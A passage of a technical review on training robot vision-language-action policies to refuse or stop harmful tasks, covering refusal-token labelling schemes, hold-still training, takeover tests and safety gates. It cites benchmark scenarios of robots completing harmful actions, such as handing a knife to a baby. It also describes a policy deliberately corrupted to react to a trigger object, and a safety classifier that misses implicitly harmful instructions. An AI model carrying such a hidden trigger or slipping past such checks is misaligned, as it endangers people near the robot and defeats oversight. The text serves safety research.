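The published real-arm figures don't include commit rates. Chen and colleagues caution that a low completion rate is evidence of refusal only if the robot also rarely starts the harmful action. The stable safe success rate rules out a general loss of skill, but the figures don't show how close the arm came to the mannequin before turning back.

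### Pairs that look or read alike

The remaining failures in simulation were mostly in pairs of safe and unsafe tasks that are hard to tell apart, such as handing an object to a baby. The two versions have almost the same image and call for the same movement, differing only in the role of one object. Failures involving hazards with distinctive objects, such as an outlet or a stove, largely disappeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policies partly learned surface patterns.

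An average can hide higher completion rates on some pairs. If two of the ten pairs accounted for all of π0's remaining completions, it would complete the harmful action in 20% of episodes on those pairs. On the real arm, unsafe handovers to the mannequin fell from 82% to 0%, but the handover group had only one unsafe instruction, so the policy may have learned to turn back whenever it received that sentence.

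Most hazards in this benchmark can be identified from the wording. The larger of the two judges detected 91.6% of the unsafe scenes from the text alone, but only 24.2% from the image alone. A policy could therefore do well by associating words such as "outlet" with turning back. The refusal demonstrations also come from the same set of scenarios as the tests, so the results don't show whether the policies would decline instructions that involve a new kind of hazard.

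Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, studied instructions for which neither the objects nor the movement reveals the harm. They added a harmful reason to each of five ordinary kitchen tasks, so that putting cream cheese in a bowl, for example, was meant to make a dog sick. The wording implied the harm, stated it as a fact or announced it bluntly. π0.5, a newer version of π0, completed 95% to 97% of the tasks at all three levels of explicitness, about the same as with a harmless reason. Human readers recognized the harmful intent in 82% of the implied cases, so most of these instructions were not truly ambiguous.

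This study also comes close to testing a refusal head on a frozen VLA. Karne and Balaji trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of several models to separate harmful from harmless instructions. It worked almost perfectly on the language and vision-language models that the VLAs were built from. After robot training, the AUROC for implied harm dropped by 27 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 20 points for π0.5. With a threshold that flagged 2% of harmless instructions, the classifier caught only 12% of the implicitly harmful instructions and 16% of the bluntly harmful ones in π0.5.

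The low detection rates are somewhat uncertain because few harmless examples were available to set the threshold. Counting words also separated the instructions almost perfectly, so part of the original signal may have come from vocabulary. Still, a developer who trains a refusal output on a finished VLA should expect a weaker signal than the original vision-language model had. Also training the rest of the network on refusals may restore the signal, but Karne and Balaji did not test this.

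### Replacing the movement with zeros

In *RoboShackles*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used harmful instructions but with a simpler response. They labeled unsafe examples with an action of seven zeros, a command not to move. They couldn't ethically record robots injuring people, so they edited real camera images. For example, they replaced a mug in the gripper with a knife and put a human hand where the mug was supposed to go. A video model then generated what might happen next.

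The training set has 6,000 such examples and 6,000 ordinary demonstrations. The researchers used it to train WoG, a policy that also predicts a compressed version of the future scene. They then tested WoG on 1,200 new hazardous scenes and counted an output as unsafe if any of the six arm-motion values exceeded 0.01 at any step. The unsafe rate fell from 98.92% to 9.67%. It was lowest (0.5%) for scenes with a human hand, where the threat is immediately visible, and highest (18.0%) for objects that could fall off an edge, where the policy has to predict the fall.

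WoG lost some skill at ordinary tasks. On one set of simulated tasks for Google's robot, its average success rate fell from 73.7% to 64.1%, and its success rate for picking up a can of Coke fell from 92.7% to 74.7%.

WoG could also have learned to hold still when it detects signs of editing rather than a hazard, because all the unsafe training images are edited and all the safe ones are original. The hazardous test images are edited too, so testing on them would not reveal this. Yin and colleagues could check by making harmless edits, such as replacing the mug with a spoon, and measuring how often the model still moves. A refusal token trained on these images would need the same check.

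Using a movement as the label also caused a practical problem. The usual software for this dataset would have converted the zero in the gripper position into a command to open the gripper. Yin and colleagues had to bypass that step so that the robot wouldn't drop the knife when it refused.

### What counts as evidence of refusal

Both projects infer refusal from what the arm does, and the right test depends on which movement the policy learned. ConflictVLA-Bench, the benchmark of false-premise instructions by Hou and colleagues, has 1,413 conflicts of four kinds: instructions that contradict themselves, missing objects, false spatial relations and physically impossible actions. Three measures describe how each run differs from the matching valid run:

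approach ratio = approach under the false premise / approach in the valid run

path similarity = exp(−d / 10 cm)

action suppression = 1 − (average action size under the false premise / average action size in the valid run)

Here "approach" is how much closer the gripper came to the object, and d is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. The approach ratio and action suppression are limited to between 0 and 1. A path similarity of 0.65, which every model exceeded over its first 20 actions, corresponds to a distance of about 4.3 cm.

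OpenVLA failed in 76.7% of the false-premise runs for which it had completed the valid version, the highest rate of the eight models. This rate may not reflect caution, because in those failures its gripper still made 69% of the usual approach on average, and its actions were only 37% smaller. Hou and colleagues also found wide variation between episodes, so some failures may have involved a real change of course.

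These measures would give the wrong result for the refusals that Chen and colleagues taught. An arm that approaches a stove and then returns home has an approach ratio near 1, makes movements of ordinary size, and may take the same first 20 actions as in the valid task. ConflictVLA-Bench would record the policy as still pursuing the task, even though it had turned back as trained. The commit rate is the better measure for this kind of refusal. If a policy produced a refusal token at the first step, there would be no path to interpret.

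A total failure can also be unrelated to the hazard. In Karne and Balaji's experiments, OpenVLA-OFT completed 19 of 20 tasks with the plain instruction, but none of 560 when the instruction included a reason. It failed even when the reason was harmless, because it couldn't handle the extra sentence, so a test with only harmful reasons would have given it a perfect safety score.

*STAGE* (2026) measures responses to both invalid and normal instructions. Unmodified OpenVLA proceeded with 92.7% of the invalid instructions. A gate placed in front of it reduced this to 2.8% but also blocked 6.0% of normal instructions.

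Prompting can similarly reduce performance on valid tasks. When Hou and colleagues told OpenVLA to check the premises first, the prompt mostly disrupted the policy. Its completion rate fell by 5.4 percentage points on tasks with false premises and by 20.2 points on valid tasks.

### Three ways to label the frames

The policies in these trials had no refusal token to learn. RationalVLA's REJ is the closest equivalent, but it belongs to a language model above the controller. In October 2026, Karne and Balaji still described the VLAs they studied as unable to refuse, because those models output only actions.

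A developer could turn the approach-and-return recordings into training data for a token. The images and instructions would stay the same, and the token would replace the recorded movement in some frames. In a model that uses the action format O'Neill and colleagues describe, the token could be a spare value in the termination slot. OpenVLA would need a new slot and one of its reserved tokens.

The choice of frames determines what the token means. The table is for a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 safe and 1,000 refusal recordings, each 80 frames long. In the refusal recordings, the arm turns back after frame 40.

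| Frames labeled "refuse" | Frames left out | Share of labels that are "refuse" | What the policy would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frame | Rest of the refusal recording | 1.2% | To judge the instruction before moving |
| Every frame until the arm turns back | The return | 33% | To decline at any point before commitment |
| Last frame of the return | None | 0.6% | To signal that it has already turned back |

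#### The first frame

This scheme is closest to a chat model's refusal token because the policy decides before the arm moves. The safe recordings supply similar first images labeled "continue".

The developer has to remove the later frames of each refusal recording from training. Consecutive images are almost identical, so if the first were labeled "refuse" and the next nine "continue", training would push a policy that receives only the current image toward a refusal probability of about 0.1.

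A more serious weakness is that the policy may not refuse once a task is under way. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* offers evidence from takeovers, in which one policy starts a task and the policy under study continues it. The researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT to hold still on prohibited tasks and varied which frames carried the "hold" label. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* gives these completion rates after a takeover on two sets of tasks:

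| Frames labeled "hold" | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Only before the gripper first closes | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| The same number, spread over the whole task | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Only from when the gripper first closes | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All three versions prevented the task when they controlled the robot from the start, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference between them. The problem comes from which images the training covers, so it would probably affect a token in the same way. A token might still behave differently, because the labels here were movements and the model outputs continuous numbers.

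A real robot could face this situation if a user changed the instruction partway through, or if the refusal probability at the first step fell just below the threshold. In the second case, a policy trained only on first frames would be unlikely to correct its mistake.

#### Every frame before commitment

Labeling the arm's whole approach addresses this weakness, because the policy would learn to refuse the instruction wherever the arm is, up to the point where harm becomes imminent. The arm makes nearly the same approach in the safe recordings, where every frame is labeled "continue". Its position is therefore a weak predictor of the correct label, and the policy has to use the objects and the instruction.

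The demonstrations should leave out the arm's return, because a policy with a memory of recent images could otherwise learn to treat a retreating arm as a cue to refuse. This cue would be useless in practice, since the policy has to refuse before any retreat begins.

The takeover results also suggest that the recordings should include frames where the gripper already holds the object. Commitment often comes after the grasp, so a planner could pick up a power bank, carry it partway to a stove and turn back. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* also retested refusal demonstrations that return home, and after takeovers the policy still turned on a prohibited stove in nearly every episode.

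A token that only ends the episode is poorly suited to frames after commitment. If the robot is already pouring, stopping with the bottle tilted may be worse than turning it upright, so those frames need a recovery movement.

This scheme increases the risk of false refusals. A third of the labels would be "refuse", far more than a household robot is likely to need, and the policy would apply what it learned at every step. The developer would have to set the threshold using complete valid episodes, including the safe half of each pair.

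#### The end of the retreat

The third scheme keeps the movement that Chen and colleagues taught and adds a token at the end. Anyone reading the log could then tell a deliberate return from a failed grasp. But the robot would still approach the hazard first, and if the arm went too far, the token would come too late to prevent harm.

The label may also be hard to learn. If the home position is where the episode began, the first and last images look the same, but one is labeled "continue" and the other "refuse". A policy that receives only the current image would do best to give each label a probability of 0.5. It might then refuse at the start, or return home and set out again. RT-1 takes the last six images as input and could use the preceding movement to tell the two apart.

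It would be simpler for the policy to produce the token as soon as it declines and for ordinary software to then move the arm back to its home position. This would still provide both the retreat and the log entry, but the policy wouldn't have to learn the return.

#### Hazards that only the scene reveals

None of the three schemes helps if the recordings teach the policy to react only to words. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve vision-language models as household agents. They refused 37.4% of tasks when the instruction stated the harm, 28.5% when it hinted at the harm and 18.2% when only the scene revealed it. Three of the models judged 88% to 96% of the instructions risky but still caused harm in 63% to 70% of episodes. VLAs, too, caused the most harm when the hazard was hidden in the scene.

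HazardArena's pairs usually change the instruction as well as the scene. A dataset for a refusal token would also need pairs in which only the scene changes, such as "turn on the stove" with an empty burner and with a towel on it. If the towel is visible from the start, the first frame can be labeled "refuse". If someone puts it there later, only the frames after that should be labeled "refuse".

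A first trial could train OpenVLA twice on the same recordings, once with the return movement and once with a token on every frame before commitment. It could leave two of the seven hazard categories out of training and compare the two versions' commits in unsafe scenes, refusals in complete safe episodes, and takeovers.

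## Holding still as a movement compared with stopping as a token (2026)

No one has yet compared a refusal token with a learned movement in the same policy, so the closest evidence comes from policies that learned to decline by holding still. Jang and colleagues taught a policy to hold still when nobody has given it a task. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* describes SAFI, which teaches a policy to hold still partway through a prohibited task. The policies in both studies output continuous numbers rather than tokens, so any conclusion about tokens must be inferred from how holding still worked or failed.

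### Policies that always start

The six policies that Jang and colleagues tested never stayed still when given an empty instruction, but they differed widely in how often they completed an unrequested task. The table gives the percentage of 200 episodes in which each policy completed a task. The first column counts only the requested task, and the other two count any of the kitchen's ten tasks.

| Policy | Normal instruction | Empty instruction | "Do something" |
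|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the researchers | 92.5 | 63.0 | 60.5 |
| Evo-1 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 68.0 |
| GR00T N1.7, public version | 96.0 | 43.5 | 51.5 |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5 | 30.5 | 37.5 |
| SmolVLA | 75.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

SmolVLA's low numbers do not indicate caution. With an empty instruction, its gripper went to the stove and touched it in 198 of 200 episodes. When told to "do something", the model usually touched nothing, but its arm typically moved about 42 cm.

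The instruction did determine which task the robot carried out. When Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T versions the instruction for a different task in the same scene, the policies completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. Without a usable instruction, each policy defaulted to one or two tasks. For example, π0.5 put the bowl on the plate in 119 of the 200 episodes with an empty instruction.

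The simplest safeguard is software that blocks all movement when the instruction is empty. It would have prevented all 188 of π0.5's completions in that condition. But it would have allowed "do something" and the meaningless string "xxx", which led to 180 and 173 completions. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction did not make any of the six policies hold still. It also lowered SmolVLA's success on normal instructions from 75.5% to 1.0%.

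A third safeguard worked better. At the first step, the software runs the policy with the actual instruction and again with an empty one, then compares the two action chunks. If they differ by no more than the policy's usual random variation, the software treats the instruction as having had no effect and holds the arm still for the whole episode. For five of the six policies, this safeguard stopped at least 96% of episodes with empty or meaningless input and wrongly stopped at most 5% of those with normal instructions. For the sixth, π0.5, it wrongly stopped 22% of episodes with normal instructions and failed to stop 34% of the "xxx" episodes.

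The gate resembles a refusal token in that a single yes-or-no decision triggers a hold that the software carries out. However, it detects whether the instruction changes the first movement, not whether the robot should obey. An instruction to hand a knife to a baby would probably change the movement and so pass the gate.

### Teaching a policy to hold still

Jang and colleagues also tried to build the response into the policy. They fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on 200 ordinary demonstrations, but in 15% of the training samples they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters. For those samples, the correct output was to keep the arm still for the whole chunk and leave the gripper unchanged. They repeated the training with three random seeds, which changed only chance details such as data order.

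The fine-tuned policies completed no task in 1,800 episodes with empty or meaningless input. A policy trained the same way but without replaced instructions completed a task in 60.5% to 63.0% of such episodes. Success on normal instructions stayed at 91.5% or higher. But the arm did not reliably stay within 5 cm of its starting position for all 300 steps, which a non-start requires. The ranges in the table cover different kinds of empty, neutral and meaningless input.

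| Training seed | Non-starts | Typical largest displacement | Success on normal instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5–100% | 2.6–3.4 cm | 95.0% |
| 1 | 1.0–57.0% | 4.8–8.1 cm | 91.5% |
| 2 | 25.0–81.0% | 4.3–5.4 cm | 94.0% |

The non-start rate exaggerates the difference between seeds, because the typical displacement is close to the 5 cm limit. Even so, all three policies drifted, because each output was a small movement and the movements added up. A displacement of 8.1 cm over 300 steps is 0.27 mm per step if the arm always drifts in the same direction.

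When an instruction named an absent object, such as "open the refrigerator door" in a kitchen without a refrigerator, the same policies moved in every episode instead of holding still. They completed some other task in 66% to 70% of these episodes, compared with 63.5% for the policy without hold training. Jang and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning taught the policies to recognize the surface form of inputs that contain no task, but not to judge whether the robot can carry out a task in the scene.

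### Drift and recognition are separate problems

A refusal token could prevent the drift. When the gate held the arm, the software commanded exactly zero movement, and the arm shifted by a few millimeters at most in 300 steps. A token could trigger the same command after a single correct output. In these tests, a policy that holds still by itself needed 38 correct outputs in a row to cover 300 steps, because the robot carried out eight actions per call.

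Part of the difference comes from the output format. A continuous output can be almost zero, and a training loss that measures distance penalizes such a small error very little. With a stop token, the policy either produces it or doesn't. Encoding movements as tokens would not eliminate small errors, because rounding to bins can make an OpenVLA-type policy drift.

A refusal token would not have helped with the instruction "open the refrigerator door". The policy started a task because its training had never paired an impossible instruction with inaction. If the researchers had replaced the hold in the same training samples with a refusal token, the policy would have learned to produce the token for empty strings and random letters, but not for the refrigerator instruction. Training data that pair the same sentence with different scenes could address this, whether the policy refuses by holding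 still or by producing a token.

### Stopping a task that has already begun

In SAFI's main test, the takeover, an unmodified OpenVLA-OFT begins the prohibited task and the retrained version has to stop it. Early takeovers happened ten steps after the gripper began to close, and mid-task takeovers halfway between that point and completion. Both versions received the same instruction.

SAFI starts from ordinary demonstrations of the prohibited task and replaces the actions in every frame. OpenVLA-OFT predicts chunks of eight actions, each with six numbers for the arm and one for the gripper. The new arm target is a command for zero movement. Because the network works with rescaled values, this target is usually not the number zero. For a component whose typical values run from q₀₁ to q₉₉ (the 1st and 99th percentiles), the target is

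h = 2 · (0 − q₀₁) / (q₉₉ − q₀₁) − 1

With an illustrative range of −20 to 30 mm, h is −0.2.

For the gripper, SAFI repeats the first command in the demonstrated chunk. If the gripper was closed around a bottle, the target keeps it closed. As a side effect, the hold target also opens the gripper at the end of a demonstration, once the demonstrator has opened it to release the object.

The training loss has two parts with equal weight:

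L = average |Â − Ā| on the prohibited task + average |Â − A| on permitted tasks

Â is the predicted chunk, Ā is the hold target and A is the demonstrated chunk. The bars denote the mean absolute difference over all 56 numbers in a chunk. Without the first part, the policy completed the prohibited task in nearly every takeover. Without the second, it held still on prohibited tasks but failed every permitted one.

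The researchers compared SAFI with several other ways to suppress a task. One, NPO-RT, trains the policy away from the demonstrated actions of the prohibited task while training it on the permitted ones. Another uses refusal demonstrations, modeled on those of Chen and colleagues, in which the arm returns to its home position. The table gives averages, in percent, over three groups of simulated tasks.

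| Training | Prohibited task completed from the start | Completed after takeover | Physical incidents after takeover | Success on permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 99.7 | 12.1 | 95.9 |
| NPO-RT | 1.5 | 31.9 | 19.9 | 95.9 |
| Refusal demonstrations | 0.2 | 11.6 | 4.1 | 87.8 |
| SAFI | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 94.6 |

Physical incidents include dropping a held object and knocking something down. The rate for the unmodified policy is hard to interpret because some incidents occur while the policy completes the task normally. In the tasks that involve putting groceries in a basket, for example, every incident occurred in a successful episode.

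The three trained policies would have seemed almost equally safe if they had been tested only from the start. But after a takeover, the NPO-RT policy completed the prohibited task in nearly a third of episodes.

The average for refusal demonstrations combines two different problems. Nearly all the completions came from the stove, which the policy turned on in 97.5% of early takeovers and in all mid-task ones. In the stove demonstrations, the arm usually turned back before the point where the mid-task takeovers began, so the policy had few examples of declining that late. In the bottle test, the policy never completed the prohibited placement, so a measure that counts only completed tasks would have rated it perfectly safe, but physical incidents occurred in 65% of mid-task takeovers.

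SAFI's hold was good but not exact. After takeovers in two of the task groups, the held object ended an average of 3.1 cm from where it had been. A scripted hold, in which software sends the zero command itself, left it 1.3 cm away. When the researchers doubled one set of mid-task tests from 220 to 440 steps, the average displacement rose from 4.8 to 6.6 cm with SAFI and stayed at 2.4 cm with the scripted hold. Completions of the prohibited task rose from 6.9% to 9.4% with SAFI and remained at zero with the scripted hold.

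All of SAFI's completions in the longer test came from one task, moving a bowl from between a plate and a small dish onto the plate. After 220 steps, the policy had completed that task in 27.5% of episodes and was still gripping the bowl in 72.5%. These figures add up to 100%, so the completions were probably the episodes in which it let go. The open-gripper targets at the end of the demonstrations may have contributed to the release.

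These results favor having the policy signal a stop and software hold the arm. However, the experiments included only tasks for which a scripted hold had already worked in a preliminary check, which partly explains the scripted hold's perfect record. SAFI also trains a separate policy for each prohibited task, using demonstrations of that task. The experiments used a single training seed, and Jang and colleagues found that the seed can make a large difference.

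In one test, the scene determined whether the robot should stop. The researchers corrupted a policy so that when a particular box was in view, it moved that box to a fixed place regardless of the instruction. They then trained the policy to hold still when it began to do this. The unwanted behavior succeeded in 87.5% of takeovers before the training and in none afterward. With no box in view, the policy completed 96.0% of its ordinary tasks. A policy can therefore learn to stop because of something it sees, at least if the cue is a single object that appeared in training.

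### Why a new instruction may have no effect

SAFI's tests kept the same instruction throughout, but a user might also change it to ask the robot to stop. *DeRail* (2026) tested this with OpenVLA-OFT. The researchers trained it on 100 recordings in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm stayed still, at positions from across the workspace. They then let the robot begin one of ten ordinary tasks and changed the instruction to "remain still" after 5 to 25 steps.

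The robot kept moving in all 50 runs. After 100 more steps, the gripper was on average 23.2 cm from where it had been when the instruction changed, and even the best run ended 10 cm away. These results are much worse than SAFI's. SAFI's hold examples came from every stage of the prohibited task, including frames in which the gripper held the object. The 100 recordings in *DeRail* always showed an open gripper, and the images within each recording were nearly identical because nothing moved.

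A further experiment suggests that seeing the gripper near an object was enough to make the policy continue the task. Using an OpenVLA-OFT policy without the extra training, the researchers placed the gripper partway to a bowl and gave the instruction "remain still". The robot picked up the bowl in all 20 trials. When they masked out everything except the robot and the bowl, it still did so in 17. When they replaced the camera images with earlier ones, so that the policy could no longer see where the gripper was, the robot never picked up the bowl.

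Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, explain why behavior cloning produces this result. In ordinary demonstrations, each episode has one instruction. At the beginning, many tasks look alike, and the policy needs the instruction to choose a movement. Once the gripper is approaching a particular bowl, the images alone reveal the task. The argument has three steps:

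1. Let χ be everything the policy observes about the robot and the scene, and let l be the instruction. Suppose that all demonstrations that pass through χ have the same instruction, g(χ).
2. Compare a policy π(a | χ, l), which uses the instruction, with another policy that ignores l in such states and outputs π(a | χ, g(χ)).
3. In the training data, l always equals g(χ) in these states. The two policies therefore make identical predictions on every training example and have the same loss.

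Training does not favor the policy that uses the instruction, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't help. The proof covers cross-entropy on tokens as well as losses on continuous numbers, so it also applies to a refusal token.

The effect appears early in an episode. In one pair of tasks, the robot had to fetch one of two identical bowls. π0 and π0.5 followed a change of instruction in 80 of 80 trials when it came at the start, but in only 2 of 80 when it came 15 steps later, well before the gripper closed on a bowl. Switches that changed only the object's destination worked for much longer. π0.5 followed all 48 that came within the first 40 steps, because the arm's approach to the object did not yet reveal where the object would go.

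This difference matters for refusal because the hazard often comes from the destination. When a robot reaches for a power bank that it could put on a tray or a stove, the policy still depends on the instruction. Once the arm is carrying the power bank toward the stove, the policy may no longer respond to the instruction.

Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GR00T. At the first step, only 11.1% of pairs of different valid instructions produced action chunks similar enough that the gate would treat them as the same. By step 75, 94.6% did. A gate that compared chunks at that point would also stop ordinary tasks, so they used the gate only at the start.

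A discrete decision has the same gap if the system makes it only once. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) uses a small network that reads a frozen VLA's internal features and chooses whether to act, reason further or halt. The network decides at the first step of an episode, before the robot moves. It is trained on whether earlier attempts succeeded or failed, so it learns to recognize tasks that are beyond the policy's ability rather than harmful ones.

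#### What this means for training a token

The mid-task training examples for a refusal token should therefore pair the same state with different instructions. An image of a gripper holding a knife could appear once with "put the knife in the drawer" and the label "continue", and once with "give the knife to the baby" and the label "refuse". The policy could no longer predict the label from the image alone, so ignoring the instruction would increase its loss.

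SAFI's data do not guarantee this. Each prohibited demonstration keeps its original instruction, so a policy could learn to hold still whenever it sees the corresponding movement. In one task group, SAFI's policies did at least as well as the original policy on the permitted tasks with the most similar instructions, which is some evidence that they did not simply stop in familiar scenes. SAFI does not test what happens when the instruction changes halfway through.

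Li and colleagues provide evidence that suitable training data can help. They generated 589 episodes in which the instruction changed partway and a scripted controller moved the arm toward the new object. The original π0.5 followed 1.2% of late switches. After ordinary behavior cloning on the new episodes, π0.5 followed 85.2%, and a version with an added component for locating the named object followed 92.1%. The policies were trained to change tasks rather than to stop, but the same kind of data could teach a policy to use a stop token.

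### What the robot should do when the token fires

A refusal token only records a decision, so the software still needs a rule for what the motors do next. "End the episode" may not be specific enough. An arm that takes position commands will usually stay at the last position it was sent, but one that takes speed commands may need the software to send an explicit zero.

The gripper needs a separate rule from the arm. The gate that Jang and colleagues tested holds the arm still and opens the gripper, which is harmless at the start of an episode because the gripper is empty. Opening it halfway through a task would make the robot drop whatever it was holding. Chen and colleagues also allow the gripper to open when their external judge refuses an action. They mainly apply the refusal before the robot commits to the harmful step, since stopping later can be physically unstable. For a token that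 can fire at any time, SAFI's rule of keeping the current grip is a better default.

Holding still can also be the wrong response. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) placed a safety filter between OpenVLA and a simulated arm to keep metal objects from coming close to both terminals of a battery and short-circuiting it. When the filter rejected a movement, it either held the arm in place or moved it away from the terminals. Holding reduced task success by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, without making the robot safer. One likely reason is that OpenVLA processes only the current image, so it will probably output the same rejected movement again if the arm stays where it is.

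In this experiment, the task was permitted and only some of the movements were dangerous. After a refusal, the robot is not supposed to complete the task, so the loss of task success is no argument against holding still. But the software has to distinguish the two cases, because the robot should try a safer route after a single movement is rejected and should make no further attempts after a refusal token.

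A robot in midair cannot hold still, because it has to land somehow. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied humanoid robots doing flips. They trained one backup policy to land on the robot's feet and another to fall in a way that protects its head and hands. At each step, the system estimates whether the robot can still finish the flip or land safely, and it chooses the least drastic option that is likely to work. It can also respond to an operator's stop request. Once it abandons the flip, it does not resume it.

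Ju and colleagues trained the landing policy on the states in which it would have to take over, with extra weight on difficult moments in flight. For the networks that predict whether a landing is possible, they found that matching the training states to those met in use mattered more than the choice of network, memory length and sensors combined. This agrees with the takeover results for robot arms.

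The table below shows how a robot arm's response could depend on its state. The first two rows follow from the experiments with scripted holds, and the others are proposals.

| State when the token fires | Response |
|---|---|
| The gripper is empty and touches nothing | Hold the arm still and end the episode |
| The gripper holds a stable object | Hold the arm still and keep the grip |
| The object is close to a hazard | Move it away by the route it came, then hold |
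| The robot is pouring or supporting something unstable | Turn the container upright or set the object down, then hold |

One token can cover all four cases if the software uses the robot's sensor readings to choose the response. The policy would then only have to learn when to refuse, and engineers could test each response separately, including when it starts mid-task. The last two responses still require a reliable estimate of where the hazard is and what the robot is holding, which neither the token nor a scripted hold provides.
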